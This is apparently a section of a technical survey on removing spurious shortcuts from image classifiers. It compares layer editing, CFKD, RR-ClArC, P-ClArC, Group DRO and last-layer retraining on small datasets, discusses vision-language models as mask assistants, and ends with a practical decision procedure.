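Suppose a layer has one input for a dog and one for a tag, with weights of 1 and 0.5. A picture with a dog and a tag gives 1.5, and its cleaned copy gives 1. If nine other pictures activate only the dog input and one activates only the tag input, the edit changes the weights to 0.95 and 0.05. The tagged picture now gives 1, and a dog without a tag gives 0.95. If dogs and tags were equally common in the other pictures, the new weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the edit would remove less of the tag's influence and harm dog recognition more.

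To find the layer to edit, the software blends the original picture into its cleaned copy in small steps. It measures how each layer's activations contribute to the change in the prediction and estimates where an edit would have the most effect. After the edit, it measures the overall accuracy and the remaining difference between the predictions for the two pictures. It repeats this until the difference is small enough or the loss of accuracy reaches a limit the engineer has set.

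The most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions in which some of the benign lesions had coloured patches beside them. The researchers removed patches by hand, covering them with skin from another region. The table compares accuracy with and without patches:

| Model | Cleaned pictures | All pictures | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
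| Fine-tuned | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Final layer edited | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Located layer edited | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

Editing the located layer cut the advantage patches gave from 26 points to 1.5. It didn't improve the model's recognition of lesions without patches, and these results don't include malignant lesions with a patch, where the shortcut would be most dangerous. In a test on ImageNet with added patterns, using one cleaned picture reduced the advantage from 10.4 points to 4.2, and using 20 reduced it to 2.1.

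The method needs less data, but someone still has to know that the patches are the problem before removing them. Removing a lawn from behind a dog is also harder than covering a patch, because something else has to take the lawn's place.

### A comparison with eight exceptions per group

Engineers often have far fewer exceptions than the 100 cats on grass in the running example. Delzer and Bender tested five corrections with exceptions this scarce, on the same five tasks as the earlier counterfactual teaching experiments.

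Each task except the follicles has two versions, each with 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation, which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the class 98% of the time, so each of the two rare groups has 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split between pictures with and without the feature and only the other is lopsided, which leaves one rare group of the same size. The follicle dataset kept its natural mixture, with 93 training pictures in the smallest group.

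They trained one ResNet18 network on each dataset and applied every correction to it:

- Last-layer retraining used a balanced subset of the training pictures.
- Group DRO adjusted the whole network.
- P-ClArC removes a concept's direction from the activations of every picture, much like ESCAPE's projection, and puts in the average value from pictures without the concept.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on the squared derivative of the class score in the concept's direction. For the cat on a lawn in the earlier TCAV example, the derivative was 0.31, so the penalty would be about 0.10.
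- CFKD, the counterfactual teaching method, added altered pictures that a teacher had judged.

Most of the next table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, each counted equally. The four methods that need group labels received correct ones. The last two rows average the published scores over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Original | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
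|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
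| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Mean of worst groups | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

One of the three methods based on explanations (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) came first on eight of the nine datasets, and CFKD came first on six. CFKD's lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC on three. On the asymmetric tissue samples, CFKD didn't raise average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause because they lacked the expertise to judge the altered tissue images.

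Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using pictures that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender took them from the training set so that every method had the same data. With eight pictures per group, the balanced set had 32, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before retraining. Its loss was close to zero, so retraining hardly changed the weights. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 pictures and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them, the method finished only 1.2 points behind CFKD.

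CFKD's teacher in this comparison was again an oracle rather than a person. To keep the comparison fair, the study gave last-layer retraining no extra data, but the oracle let CFKD benefit indirectly from data without the bias. CFKD's scores therefore show what a well-informed teacher who never tires might achieve. The software made four altered versions of each of the 1,000 pictures, and a person would need 1.8 hours to judge them all at 1.6 seconds each. Each judgment would probably take much longer if the teacher had to compare two tissue samples.

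The study is also not an independent test of CFKD, because both researchers worked on *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, the 2025 paper about it. CFKD's averages on the four symmetric datasets and the follicles are identical in the two papers, but the scores for last-layer retraining, a baseline, differ. From the earlier paper to the later one, they rise from 73.3% to 82.7% for follicles and fall from 71.9% to 63.2% for tissue. These differences of about nine points are larger than many of the gaps between methods.

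### When software has to find the groups

In a second experiment, Delzer and Bender replaced the correct group labels with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they looked at plots of the heatmaps and drew the boundaries between clusters by hand. Even though they knew which feature to look for, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

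For smiles, SpRAy's labels put 30 pictures in one rare group, but only 6 belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's score fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the follicles it fell to 68.8%, lower than before any correction. Sometimes the clusters reflected a different feature, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour behind blond people. These may be real spurious correlations, but an engineer who assumed the clusters represented hospitals or genders would correct the wrong feature.

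Having two validation pictures per group also made it hard to choose settings. A network that gets only half of each rare group right has a one in sixteen chance of classifying all four rare validation pictures correctly. If an engineer tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will get all four right. This problem is worst for methods with many settings. On the follicles, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with the settings that did best in validation, while another way of computing the concept vector would have given 81.1%.

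### Asking a vision-language model instead of a person

In 2022, Petryk and colleagues proposed language-guided attention, an early way to replace drawn masks. The engineer describes the relevant object in words, such as "bird", and a pretrained vision-language model produces a map of the regions that match the description. The classifier is then trained with a loss that discourages it from using other regions. One phrase can cover a whole dataset, whereas GRADIA needs a drawing for each image.

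Correcting a model's attention only works if the masks are accurate. In 2026, Hundal and colleagues used regions guessed by CLIP as masks, and one transformer's attention maps barely overlapped the pets, though it classified them as accurately as it did with real masks.

A language model that names the concept shared by a group of errors can also be wrong. For example, VISLIX's explanation attributed errors to towels and pillows that had probably just hidden part of a dog. An engineer can test such an explanation as a hypothesis, but a wrong mask is harder to notice because it goes straight into training.

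The most serious errors are those the assisting model shares with the classifier. Vision-language models learn from large collections of pictures in which dogs are often on grass and boats are nearly always on water. CLIP can misclassify a banana as a zebra because of a word written on the picture, so it may be unreliable for checking a classifier that relies on written tags. The 124 spurious correlations in SpuriVerse were found in vision-language models.

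*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* suggests that a specialised model can also rely on spurious associations. The paper tested cancer classifiers built on UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, using 1,000 pictures in which the hospital nearly always matched the diagnosis. Training only a final layer gave an average accuracy of 70.6% over the four groups, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 67.9%. A small network trained from scratch reached 55.3%. Pretraining helped, but UNI's features still let the classifier use the hospital as a clue. An assistant built on the same features might accept a change of stain as a change of diagnosis.

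A low overall error rate doesn't rule out errors concentrated in one group. Suppose an assistant draws wrong masks for 100 of the 2,000 cats and dogs, an error rate of 5%. If the mistakes are scattered at random, about five of them affect cats on grass. If they all affect cats on grass, every mask for that rare group is wrong, and training may strengthen the shortcut. A person should therefore check the masks of the exceptions separately. If 50 randomly chosen masks of cats on grass contain no mistakes, the error rate for that group is probably below 6%.

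### The case for people and the case for automation

If every dog in the training data stands on grass and every cat sits indoors, a classifier can fit the labels equally well by detecting dogs or by detecting grass. No algorithm can tell from these data alone which one the engineer meant. That information can come from a person, a dataset that somebody has balanced, or a model that has learned about dogs from other data. For a task-specific rule, such as counting the cell layers in a follicle, an expert may be the only reliable source.

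Chew and Wang's results show how much this information helps. All their methods trained on the same pictures, including the balanced set. The methods that had to guess the groups gained less than last-layer retraining on five of the six datasets. On Spuco-Animals they gained at most 6 points, compared with 23 for last-layer retraining. Guessing the groups from the training loss finds pictures that are hard to classify, but they may be hard for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature.

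Automation is useful because the engineer needs this judgement only once. After someone has labelled the backgrounds, a script can correct every new version of the classifier in the same way, and other people can repeat the result. P-ClArC's fine-tuning typically took one or two minutes in Delzer and Bender's study. Human judgements vary more. Two people who marked the concepts of the same word-based bottleneck model for cats and dogs agreed on fewer than half of them. People can also remove useful evidence by mistake, and their time costs more than the computer's.

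Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different stages. People have the advantage while the feature is unknown or its relevance is in doubt. Once the engineer can label the feature and has enough exceptions, people have little reason to judge heatmaps one by one. Neither Delzer and Bender nor Chew and Wang compared the two approaches with the same amount of human time, so it isn't clear how many exceptions make automatic correction the better choice.

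### A decision procedure

1. If nobody knows the feature, begin with a person. Someone can inspect errors and slices, or judge altered pictures, which doesn't require a name for the feature. Clusters of heatmaps can suggest candidates, but a person has to interpret them. If nobody has time, a method that guesses the groups may still help a little.

2. Once the feature is known, set aside exceptions for testing before correcting anything. Two pictures per group are far too few to choose between corrections, and even 100 can't reveal small differences.

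3. If dozens of exceptions per group remain for training, retrain the last layer first, on pictures the network hasn't seen. Eight per group did little in Delzer and Bender's study, while 93 raised the average by ten points. If the feature lies beside the object, as grass does, try Deep Attention Reweighting next.

4. If exceptions are scarce and the feature is separate from the object, change the pictures or mark them. For a tag or a coloured patch, remove it from 10 or 20 pictures and edit one layer. For a background, use outlines to paste the objects elsewhere, or collect yes-or-no answers about heatmaps if outlines would take too long.

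5. If the feature overlaps the object, as colour and size do, don't rely on masks or Deep Attention Reweighting. With enough exceptions, use last-layer retraining or Group DRO. With only a few, RR-ClArC is worth trying, but its results depend heavily on its settings. Counterfactual teaching is the better choice if the software can alter the feature convincingly and the teacher can see whether the class has changed.

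6. If expert time is scarce, reserve it for questions that others can't answer. Crowd workers can say whether a highlight is on a bird, and a vision-language model can draft the masks. The expert should decide whether the feature is legitimate evidence, label the exceptions in the test set, and check a sample of the drafted masks for those exceptions.
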